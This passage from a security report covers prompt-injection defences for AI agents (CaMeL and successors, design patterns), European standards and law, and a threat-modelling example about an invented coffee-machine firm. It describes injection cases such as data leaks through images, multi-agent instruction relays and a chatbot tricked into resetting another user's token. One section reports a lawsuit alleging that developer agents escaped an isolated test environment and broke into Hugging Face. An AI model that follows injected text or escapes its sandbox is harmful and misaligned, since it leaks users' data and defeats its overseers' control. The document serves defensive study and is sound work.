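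The policies must also cover every way data can leave the application. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in Copilot's answer, without calling a sending tool. The data-injection study extended CaMeL's policies to check the final answer given to the user. A developer would also need policies for any feature that displays images, saves files or opens links.

### Whether newer designs lose less

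Later designs try to keep CaMeL's protection while completing more tasks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need more efficient ways to track data and principled rules for relaxing its labels when that is safe. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, has one such rule. Its privileged model can declare in the program that a particular untrusted value may go to a particular tool. The model makes this exception before it reads any outside text, so an attacker's text cannot influence the decision. Randori also tests its program on made-up data first, so it can correct mistakes without learning anything from the user's real accounts.

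With its checks always on, Randori completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks with two models and 65 per cent with a third. Only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment based on a file that the attacker had altered. When Garby and colleagues retested two of the models without the exceptions, no attacks succeeded, but completion fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent with one and from 65 to 54 per cent with the other. The exceptions therefore make the agent somewhat more useful but slightly less secure. These results cover only 16 banking tasks, so they do not show that the same approach would work for a busy mailbox.

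*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses a programming language's type system to reject code that would send private data where it should not go. TACIT lets a single model read results and decide the next step, so it does not need CaMeL's two models. This makes the agent simpler to build but not much more useful, since it completed roughly as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. As with CaMeL, the only attack counted as successful was a quotation from hotel reviews. CaMeLoT checks a program before it runs, so the user does not discover halfway through that a policy forbids the next step.

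Stronger models also help. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks with the policies off, so their results show only the effect of planning in advance. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because a result revealed the need for an extra step that the program had not allowed for.

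Advance planning is hardest when an agent works through a computer's screen. Foerster and colleagues had a model write a program covering every situation it predicted. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of the best unrestricted agents. It also had no data policies, because a rule about "click" is of little use without information about what is being clicked.

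Google has adopted a looser version of the idea in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action the browser agent proposes. The critic receives only a description of the action, never the web page. Parker says that the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired it, and Google Cloud presents it as part of Chrome's automatic browsing for companies.

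In Chrome, the model that plans the actions still reads untrusted pages, so an attacker can influence the plan, which CaMeL prevents. The critic may reject a bad action, but it is less reliable than a fixed rule. Chrome does have a fixed rule for one common way of leaking data, which restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones. It also limits which sites the agent can use for a task, although the first version did not distinguish read-only sites from those where the agent may also click and type. Chrome's design gives the agent more freedom than CaMeL would, but its security guarantee is weaker.

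Newer designs lose less usefulness, especially with stronger models and carefully chosen exceptions. But none of these tests shows a general-purpose agent that keeps CaMeL's full protection without any loss of usefulness.

### Simpler patterns, and the rule of dropping privileges

Many applications do not need a general-purpose agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build more limited agents. All six share the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

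| Pattern | What it forbids | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may only choose from prepared actions and never sees their results | The developer must anticipate every kind of request |
| Plan, then execute | Results cannot change the list of actions | The agent cannot add a step it did not foresee, and outside text can still alter what it sends |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document cannot affect how the others are handled, and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The task must divide into separate documents, and a hostile document can still get itself misclassified |
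| Dual LLM | The model with tools cannot see untrusted text | The values it passes to tools may be false |
| Code, then execute | Outside text cannot change the program | The program must anticipate what it will find, and its inputs may be false |
| Context minimisation | The user's prompt cannot influence the final answer, because the software removes it first | The answer can no longer take account of details in the prompt |

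CaMeL is an example of the "code, then execute" pattern, with tags and policies added to handle false inputs. For a narrower job, another pattern may take less work. A program that looks for invoices in a folder can have a separate model answer yes or no for each file. Text injected into a file could then get that file wrongly accepted as an invoice, but it could not make the program open other files.

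Tests of CaMeL suggest that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are too optimistic about email and calendar assistants, at least once policies are on. They expect a fixed plan to make such an assistant only slightly less useful, because outside text should rarely decide which actions it takes or in what order. The problem appears in one of their own examples, where a user asks the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan is always to read the email, search the mailbox and reply, but the sender determines what the assistant searches for. A policy that stops private data from going to the sender would prevent theft but also block the reply the user asked for, so someone still has to decide which information this sender may have.

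David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing. This rule is simpler than any of these patterns and needs no interpreter or tags. It is enough for an assistant that only summarises email.

The rule is much more restrictive for the request about Bob. A single model would have only a guest's privileges after reading notes that the guest can edit, so it could neither fetch nor send the budget. Splitting the work between two models avoids this, because the quarantined model that reads the notes has no privileges, and the privileged model never reads them.

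But if a developer followed the rule only that far, the assistant could still send the budget to the guest. The rule limits what a model may do while reading the notes, but not how the address is used afterwards. CaMeL in effect applies the rule to values as well as models, so an address taken from the guest's text cannot be used to send the guest a private document. This protection is the best reason to accept CaMeL's extra complexity, but it matters only when the assistant acts on what it has read.

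### Users who assemble their own tools

Only the client's developer can add CaMeL, because it replaces the part of the client that decides which tool to call. The design works best when the developer knows all the tools in advance, because someone has to describe each tool's output, decide whose text that output may contain and write a policy for using the tool. A user who connects a new MCP server in an afternoon will rarely do any of this.

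A new tool can also introduce hostile text into the privileged model, which is meant to receive only trusted text. The privileged model needs the tools' descriptions to write its program, and CaMeL treats those descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned one reaches the model before the quarantined model is involved. The policies might still block a theft, but the program would no longer reflect only what the user wanted. To prevent this, the client would have to accept descriptions only from vetted suppliers.

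Combining agents causes a further problem, even if each one uses CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second sent messages and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database, which the database agent and the coordinator treated as data. But the coordinator included the summary, and the instruction with it, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

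Attacks of this kind were rare in the team's larger test. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately. Every remaining success involved text that became trusted as it passed from one agent to another. The team stopped them all by making agents send instructions and data separately and keep the tags attached. This works if one developer controls every agent, but a user who combines agents from different companies would need those companies to adopt the same method.

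A client using CaMeL could treat the output of every unfamiliar tool as untrusted, but its users would then get frequent approval requests about tools they do not understand.

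## The ETSI standard and the law: who is required to do what

Standards and laws limit a developer's choice about whether to build something like CaMeL and an employer's choice about whether to check its OAuth grants. The standard that deals most directly with AI security comes from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing. ETSI (2025) launched it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles divided into 72 points. In December it published a successor, EN 304 223, as a full European Standard. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the new version builds on a UK government code of practice and on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies.

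### Five parties, and what the standard asks of them

ETSI's EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), names five parties. Developers create or adapt a model or system, so the term covers both the model provider and the application developer. System Operators deploy a system in their infrastructure or maintain it. Data Custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data the system uses. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and Affected Entities are other people and technologies that do not necessarily interact with it. One organisation can hold several roles. A company that runs an assistant for its staff is usually both System Operator and Data Custodian, and its security team does much of the work of both roles.

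ETSI writes "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The table lists requirements and recommendations separately for the three parties closest to a data leak.

| Subject | Developers | System Operators | End-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Required: analyse threats, and do so again when a setting changes. Recommended: review the analysis regularly and include attacks specific to AI | The same. Also required: apply controls, taking cost and the company's risk tolerance into account | Nothing |
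| Access limits | Required: give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess their risk | The same | Required: protect sensitive data against unauthorised access |
| Logging | Required: keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts. Recommended: log changes to system prompts | Required: log system and user actions. Recommended: check the logs for anomalies | Nothing |
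| Disclosure of flaws | Required: publish a policy for reporting flaws, and tell System Operators about security updates and about threats the Developer cannot resolve | Required: publish a policy, and pass the same information on to End-users | Nothing |
| User guidance | Required: give outside System Operators the information they need. Recommended: tell End-users which uses are prohibited | Required: explain use, configuration, limitations and possible failures. Recommended: tell End-users which uses are prohibited | Nothing |

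The single requirement on end users is odd, because its examples of sensitive data are training and test data, which few employees and almost no consumers hold. The principle it belongs to also applies "primarily" to the other parties. ETSI says it defined end users as a group because the code of practice expects the other parties to inform and protect them. That is a sensible starting point, since few testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command.

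The standard is weaker on prompt injection. It names the indirect kind only in its introduction, and its examples for threat modelling are data poisoning and two attacks that reveal what a model was trained on. Another provision requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that their systems withstand "adversarial AI attacks", a term that ETSI defines broadly enough to include an injected email. No mail assistant built on today's models could meet a strict reading of this requirement. ETSI concedes elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite any controls, so an auditor would presumably accept a reasonable effort, but the standard gives little guidance on how much effort is enough.

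The rule on permissions is more useful. The mail assistant whose job was to summarise would violate it, because it could also send email. But an assistant whose job includes answering email needs the sending tool, so it can have the whole lethal trifecta and still comply. The agent in the GitHub demonstration would also comply if its job was to work across all the owner's repositories. ETSI's rule limits each permission to what the system's function requires, whereas the trifecta arises from a combination of permissions that may each be necessary. Someone carrying out the added duty to assess the permissions' risk could identify that combination, if they know to look for it.

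### Whether anyone has to comply

No company has to follow EN 304 223 unless a law or contract makes it binding. Its deadlines apply to national standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no directive or regulation as its basis. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* calls it the first globally applicable European Standard focused on securing AI, meaning that companies outside Europe can also use it but don't have to.

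Following the standard does not give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the EU's AI Act either. Only harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal do that. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had by then published one, on quality management, after missing two deadlines, and were still developing the rest.

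A large customer can still make EN 304 223 a condition of buying a product, and ETSI has published a companion document, TS 104 216, for checking whether a system conforms. A customer that sets this condition should add its own terms on combined permissions, because a product could pass the check and still combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out.

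### A flaw in the product, and a product nobody approved

If a researcher found another flaw like EchoLeak, most of the duties in the standard would fall to Microsoft, as the Developer. It would need a published way to receive the report, an incident plan and, where possible, a patch. It would also have to notify System Operators of the update. The customer would have to keep Copilot's permissions narrow and log what the system and its users do, although the useful traces of EchoLeak were on Microsoft's servers.

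The standard sets no deadline for the patch and does not clearly require Microsoft to warn customers while it works on one. The duty to pass on threats covers those that a Developer "cannot" resolve, and Microsoft expects to resolve a flaw it is repairing. A warning would also tell attackers where to look, but without one, customers cannot decide whether to switch the product off for their most exposed staff.

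No Developer, however, can fully resolve prompt injection in general. Under the same provision, every Developer of an assistant that reads outside text would therefore have to tell System Operators about the threat, and the System Operators would have to tell End-users. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that the warning include a detailed description, the possible effects and what to do about them, so a vague sentence in a help page might be enough to comply.

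It is much harder to say who must act when an employee connects an unapproved product, as at Vercel. The standard requires a Developer or System Operator that "chooses" an outside provider to check it first, but here the company made no choice. The employee is an End-user and has no duty to ask anyone. The product's supplier is the Developer and probably also the System Operator, so a presentation tool that requests access to everything in a Google account would go against the rule on permissions. If the supplier then suffers a break-in, ETSI only recommends that it help users contain the damage.

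The employer best fits the role of Data Custodian because it controls who may use its data. Data Custodians must keep an inventory of assets and the connections between them, and must protect sensitive data. An employer that did this properly would discover the new grant, but perhaps only after the supplier had copied the files. The standard does not expressly require approval before a user connects a product.

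### European law in December 2026

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoned training data, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make the model err. A hidden instruction in a document would plausibly count as such an input. The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

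Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July, amended the AI Act and postponed the original deadline of 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

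Even then, most of the assistants that leaked data in the cases above will fall outside Article 15, because summarising email and reading bug reports are not on the list of high-risk uses. David C's example of a system that scores job applicants is on the list. A company that repurposes a general assistant to rank applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's duties. Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to secure the model and its physical infrastructure. This rule mainly protects the model from theft and does little for a user whose mailbox the model can read.

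The Cyber Resilience Act already imposes reporting duties on manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software. Since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. The reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to national response teams, according to ENISA's factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

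Two limits exclude most of the cases in this field so far. Someone must be exploiting the flaw, and nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak or its successors. The software must also run on the customer's side. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance the Commission adopted in July, explains that software that runs remotely regularly falls outside the Act. An assistant that people use only through a website would therefore usually be exempt, although cloud providers can be required to report incidents under another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive.

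A browser extension is different because the user installs it. If the maker designed the remote service behind it, and the extension could not perform one of its functions without that service, the service counts as part of the product. On that reading, Claude for Chrome is probably covered, and Anthropic would have to report an attack that used forged clicks to read people's mail. It would not have to report Manifold's demonstration alone. A free, open-source MCP server published by a volunteer would generally be exempt, since nobody has placed it on the market in the Act's sense.

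The Act's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess risks before selling a product and repair flaws without delay, normally for at least five years. According to Orrick, the guidance does not let them base the acceptable level of risk on their own risk tolerance or on cost, which is stricter than ETSI's rule for System Operators. If no available measure deals adequately with a risk, the manufacturer may have to change what the product does. For prompt injection, an authority could conclude that an installed agent must not read strangers' text and send messages in the same session, which would give Meta's Rule of Two something like legal force. But the guidance is not binding, and no authority has yet had to decide this.

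The new Product Liability Directive concerns compensation and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A person who suffers damage will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A missing security update can make the manufacturer liable, and an attacker's part in the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes.

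The directive covers software, but it offers little help when data is stolen. It provides compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to private property, and for the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. Its recitals state that an infringement of privacy does not by itself create liability. Someone could therefore have a claim under the directive if an injected instruction made an agent delete their family photographs, but normally not if it made the agent send them to a stranger. A company that lost its customer list could not use the directive.

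For leaked personal data, the most important law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It places the main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A company that connects Copilot to its staff's mailboxes is normally the controller of the personal data in them, and Microsoft is the processor, which handles the data on the company's behalf. Both must protect the data with security appropriate to the risk. If data leaks, the processor must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must notify the data protection authority, generally within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification to the authority only for high-risk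 leaks.

A leak does not automatically mean that the controller broke the law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a data theft from Bulgaria's tax agency, that a successful attack does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was appropriate. The court also held that a person's fear of misuse can count as damage. The rule on security would probably have favoured the customer in the case of EchoLeak, who could have cited Ravia's statement that no setting would have prevented the attack. That argument would have been weaker for a customer that had shared its salary files with all its staff.

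The GDPR also covers unapproved products better than the ETSI standard does. An employer must take steps to ensure that its staff handle personal data only on its instructions, and must have a contract with any company that processes the data on its behalf. If an employee gives an unknown supplier access to a work mailbox, the employer may have no such contract and still has to explain how the employee was able to grant that access. Blocking new grants by default is one way to meet the duty. But the GDPR applies only to personal data. Many of the secrets stored at Vercel were access keys, which are not personal data in themselves, so for those the customers had to rely mainly on their contracts.

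### California's suit against OpenAI

A US lawsuit over AI agents is testing a different part of the law. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed it against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The previous July, OpenAI's agents had left a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. The case concerns the developer's own agents, acting without any instruction injected by an outsider, rather than an assistant that leaked its user's data.

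The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it from the victim. It says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California wants the court to order changes, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. The court has not yet decided any of these issues.

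California relies on two claims, and the second would apply more readily to data leaks. The state first argues under public nuisance law that OpenAI's conduct endangers the public at large, which fits agents that attack strangers' computers better than an assistant that leaks one customer's mail. Its second claim, under the state's unfair competition law, rests partly on the allegation that OpenAI promised strict monitoring and did not follow its own policies. A company that advertises a secure assistant while ignoring reports of a flaw could face a similar claim, and a court could decide it without settling whether developers are responsible for everything their agents do.

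### What contracts and reporting policies leave to the customer

But providers usually push responsibility onto users, as Anthropic does with its Chrome extension. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe limited its liability to the larger of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Where that limit was valid, someone on the free plan who lost the contents of a mailbox could have recovered at most $100.

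In Europe, clauses that limit liability have less effect against people who suffer harm. The Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from excluding their liability by contract. An outsider, such as someone whose medical details were in a leaked email, never agreed to the provider's terms, so those terms cannot take away their right to compensation under the GDPR. Limits on liability generally hold between two companies, so a business customer may have to compensate the people in its files and then recover only a small part of that money from the supplier whose product leaked the data.

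Customers get even less from policies for reporting flaws, because these are mostly written for the researchers who find the flaws. ETSI requires a clear, accessible policy. Anthropic could have met that requirement and still left the forged-click flaw open for weeks after Manifold reported it. Cursor could also have met it while answering Zenity's report only with advice to users. In December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to repair flaws without delay will fill part of this gap for installed products. Customers of hosted services will have to negotiate for prompt repairs, and few are large enough to do so.

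### The party best able to prevent the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For a flaw like EchoLeak, that is the developer. Suppose a repair costs the developer €500,000, and each of 20,000 customers would otherwise spend €1,000 on a partial workaround. The customers would spend €20 million in total and still be less safe than with the repair. But a developer that does not have to pay for leaks may put off the repair, because the losses fall on other people.

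In its complaint, California makes the related argument that businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is easiest to accept when the victim had no part in the decision, as with Hugging Face or a stranger whose details are in someone else's mailbox. The argument is weaker for a company that bought an assistant and connected it to all its files, because the company chose the risk and gets the benefit.

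The main objection is that several parties often control part of the same loss. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year and would cause €2 million of damage, the expected loss is €20,000 a year. The developer can halve the chance of success by closing an exit channel, and the customer can halve the damage by correcting its file permissions. Either step saves €10,000 a year, and both together save €15,000. But if one party is liable for the whole loss, the other saves nothing by taking its step and so has no financial reason to take it.

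In the Vercel breach, Context.ai, Vercel and the employee each controlled a different step. An insurer or a court would have to decide how much each omission contributed, and the companies involved hold much of the evidence.

For personal data, the GDPR makes each controller or processor that shares responsibility for the damage liable to the victim for the whole amount. A company that pays in full can then recover the others' shares from them. The victim does not have to work out who controlled what, and each company still has a reason to prevent its own part of the loss. This seems better than choosing a single responsible party in advance, provided that the companies' contracts do not prevent them from recovering those shares. A supplier that has limited its liability to a year's fees has little reason to fear a customer's claim, even if it could have prevented most of the harm.

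## One assistant, three threat models: a worked example

When several parties each have some control over the same loss, each needs a threat model covering what it can see and change. Tollbridge, the company in the example below, and all figures about it are invented.

Tollbridge rents coffee machines to 3,000 offices in Ireland and repairs them, often at night. Of its 40 staff, two are developers, six answer customers' email, and one is an IT manager who also handles all the security work. About 200 customer emails arrive each working day, spread over ten hours. The developers have built an assistant on a model that an outside provider runs. The assistant reads each email, looks up the customer's record, searches the web for manuals and parts, and sends a reply.

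A customer's record holds contact details, the contract, invoices, engineers' notes and the code for the office door. The door code needs the most protection, because a thief could use it to enter the building.

### The developers' map

The developers start by writing down how data moves:

1. The mail server passes an email to the application.
2. The application adds its own instructions and sends everything to the model provider.
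3. The model outputs tool calls. The application runs them and adds the results to the prompt.
4. The model writes a reply, and the application sends it.
5. The application copies each step to a log.

They then mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between parties or programs with different rights. One lies between the internet and the mail server, another between Tollbridge and the model provider, and a third between the application and the customer database. A fourth, around the model itself, is easier to overlook. nccdavid (2024) argued in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* that architects should treat a language model as a potential threat actor and give it nothing they would withhold from an attacker. An application designed this way checks every tool call as if a stranger had sent it.

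Include Security's *LLMs in Applications* reduces the developer's analysis to one main question, "what can the model access?", because anyone who can write to the model may be able to access the same things. In its example, a support chatbot can reset users' access tokens and has been told to let people reset only their own. Eve, a user, asks it to reset Bob's token, and it refuses. She then says Bob requested the reset, and the chatbot gives her his new token.

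The developers next mark every entry for outside text and every exit for data.

| Part of the system | How outside text gets in | How data gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Subject, body, sender's name, attachments, quoted messages | Recipients, text, attachments, links and images in the reply |
| Customer records | Notes that engineers copied from customers' messages | No direct exit, because the assistant can only read them |
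| Web | Search results and pages | Search terms and the addresses of pages it opens |
| Model provider | None from Tollbridge's customers except through the prompt | The whole prompt |
| Logs | Copies of hostile emails and pages | Anyone who can open the logs |

This first design has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. A stranger could send one email asking for the door codes of every office on a street, and the assistant would be able to look up the codes and send them back.

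### Using checklists to find threats

The map shows where an attack could happen. To work out what could happen there, the developers can use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. For each component and data flow, the developers ask whether any of the six applies. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds on such an analysis of a healthcare assistant.

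| Kind of threat | Example at Tollbridge |
|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | A stranger forges a customer's email address |
| Tampering: changing data | A hostile web page changes the advice in a reply |
| Repudiation: denying an action that nobody can prove | No record shows which email led to a harmful reply |
| Information disclosure: revealing private data | A reply contains another office's door code |
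| Denial of service: making a system unusable | Someone sends thousands of long emails and uses up the month's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining extra rights | A customer's email makes use of the assistant's access to every record |

STRIDE sorts threats by six kinds of effect, so it has no category for prompt injection, which can cause most of them. Developers who had never heard of prompt injection could complete the table and still overlook it. OWASP's lists fill that gap. The August 2026 edition of its list for LLM applications ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second, and excessive agency third.

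The ranking is a weaker guide to how likely an attack is. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking and incident data one-quarter. Of the 7,714 incidents OWASP collected, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On those data alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count could also be low because attackers have easier methods or victims never notice the attacks.

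Two of the lower entries are useful to Tollbridge. Improper output handling, in tenth place, now covers programs that automatically load images or other resources named in a model's output, so the developers would have a reason to check how staff view the assistant's text. Misinformation is seventh, although it ranks near the top in the incident data. It covers a reply that quotes the wrong price, which can happen without an attacker.

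OWASP has a separate list for agentic applications because a model that chooses tools creates further risks. Tollbridge's assistant chooses tools, so its developers need both lists. The agentic list has ten entries, including agent goal hijack, identity and privilege abuse, and human-agent trust exploitation (Giskard, 2025). OWASP (2025) gives EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack. In trust exploitation, an agent's polished explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions (Tenable, 2025). Tollbridge should consider this risk before relying on staff to approve replies.

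MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS helps the developers think of an attack as a sequence of steps. Someone who wants door codes might first write as an ordinary customer to see how the assistant replies, then test which instructions it follows, and only then ask for the codes. The IT manager could therefore look for odd emails days before a theft. Nagaraja and Bahsi combined ATLAS with an OWASP list and conventional threats, then assigned the resulting threats to eight boundaries in their healthcare system. The 2026 OWASP list also has an appendix that matches its ten risks to ATLAS and eight other frameworks.

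None of these lists includes door codes, so someone who knows the business has to point out that a field in the customer database contains a code that opens a building.

### The design before and after

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a similar assistant, which an attacker tricks with an incoming email into searching the mailbox and forwarding private data. OWASP suggests using a read-only mail tool, limiting the OAuth grant to reading, or having a person review and send each message. OWASP's assistant only summarises email, so it doesn't need a sending tool. Tollbridge wants replies, so its developers give the assistant a tool that saves drafts rather than sending them. Nylas, which sells software for connecting applications to mailboxes, recommends the same change and notes that a user can delete a malicious draft with one click.

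| Function | Before | After | What Tollbridge loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying | The assistant sends email to any address | It saves a draft. Code sets the recipient to the address on the customer's record, and a member of staff sends it | Replies at night, and about a minute of staff time per draft |
| Looking up records | Any record, with every field | Only the record of the customer who wrote, without the door code | Automatic help for people who write from an unknown address |
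| Searching the web | Any search and any page | Code builds a search from a product in the catalogue and one of ten question types, and opens only manufacturers' sites | Answers from repair forums and independent parts shops |
| Displaying text | Formatting, images and any link | Plain text, with links only to Tollbridge and manufacturers | Diagrams in replies |

The model requests "the record" without ever supplying a customer number, and ordinary code finds the customer by the sender's address. Include Security recommends the same approach for its chatbot, with the user's identity carried in a part of the request that the model cannot write. In effect, the code limits the assistant's privileges to those of the customer whose email it is reading.

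A stranger can still forge a customer's email address, and the code will then fetch that customer's record. But the draft goes to the address on file, whatever reply address the email gives, so the forger receives nothing. An intruder who has taken over the customer's mailbox would receive the reply, which is one reason to give the assistant no access to the door code.

The web search shows why several limits are better than one. With 300 products and ten question types, the assistant can make 3,000 different searches. Two searches in a row allow nine million combinations, more than enough to encode any of the 10,000 four-digit door codes. An attacker who could see the searches might therefore read a code from them, much as Ayush Paul's site recovered a user's name from the links Claude followed. But a thief is unlikely to see a manufacturer's search traffic, and the assistant no longer has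 the code to reveal.

The safer design takes more staff time. Suppose 20 of the 200 daily emails come from unknown addresses and take five minutes each to answer by hand, while drafts for the other 180 take a minute each to check. Staff would then spend 4 hours 40 minutes a day on email, compared with almost none under the first design. Answering all 200 by hand would take 16 hours 40 minutes, so the assistant still saves 12 hours a day.

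Staff who check 30 drafts a day will skim some of them, so the developers should not count on approval to prevent theft. Code chooses both the record and the recipient, so a carelessly approved draft will normally show a customer only their own details. Approval is more useful against mistakes that code cannot detect, such as promising a refund that Tollbridge does not owe.

### Scoring two threats

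The developers cannot make every change in the first week, so they need to prioritise them. Nagaraja and Bahsi propose a method based on attack-defence trees. The root of a tree is the attacker's goal, its branches are ways to reach the goal, and each defence is attached to the step it hinders. Nagaraja and Bahsi divide an attack path into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and execution, which is the attack itself.

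Each step receives an exploitability score from CVSS 3.1, the formula behind the severity ratings of the Copilot flaws:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV (attack vector) depends on how close the attacker must be, and is 0.85 for an attack over the internet. AC (attack complexity) is 0.77 if the attack needs no special conditions and 0.44 if it does. PR (privileges required) is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account. UI (user interaction) is 0.85 if nobody else has to act and 0.62 if somebody does. The method takes the highest score when the attacker can choose between steps, and the lower score when the attacker needs both a precondition and an execution step. It then adds the impact once, at the goal (3.60 for a serious loss of confidentiality alone), and rounds up to one decimal place.

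The first threat is a hostile email that obtains another customer's record. Anyone can send an email, and Nagaraja and Bahsi give indirect prompt injection the easiest value on all four factors. Both steps therefore score 3.89 for exploitability, and the total is 7.5. If a hostile web page does the same, the attacker also needs the assistant to find the page. This makes complexity high, which lowers exploitability to 2.22 and the total to 5.9.

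| Threat | First design | With drafts | With drafts and limited lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile email obtains another customer's record | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Hostile web page obtains another customer's record | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The scores in the first column support dealing with email first, which is sensible. The scores in the other columns are less reliable. Limiting lookups protects other customers' records from both attacks, but it doesn't change the score for the web page, because complexity has only two levels and was already high. The method also overrates weak defences. Marking off outside text in the prompt counts as raising complexity from low to high, just as a limit in code does, although adaptive attacks usually beat similar defences in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

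A rule for combining steps can even make a system look safer when it has become more exposed. Nagaraja and Bahsi give the execution step the complexity that most of its preconditions have, and they treat a tie as high. Suppose the developers draw the email and the web page as two ways into the same attack. The email has low complexity and the web page high, so the tie makes the execution step high. The combined path then scores 5.9, down from 7.5 for the email alone, even though the attacker can still use the email.

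In Nagaraja and Bahsi's case study, 13 of the 15 attack branches scored 7.5 before any defences. They acknowledge the clustering and advise using the scores to rank and compare. Monitoring does not change the scores, since it doesn't make a single attack harder to carry out. Tollbridge can use the scores to compare two designs against the same attack, but a score of 5.3 does not mean the assistant is safe. The formula also gives a stolen invoice and a stolen door code the same impact if the developers rate both losses as serious. The developers should remove the door codes first, regardless of the scores.

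### The security team's model

Tollbridge's IT manager did not write the assistant and should assume that the developers have made a mistake somewhere. The security team's threat model therefore covers what the assistant may connect to, how anyone would notice a leak, and how to respond to one.

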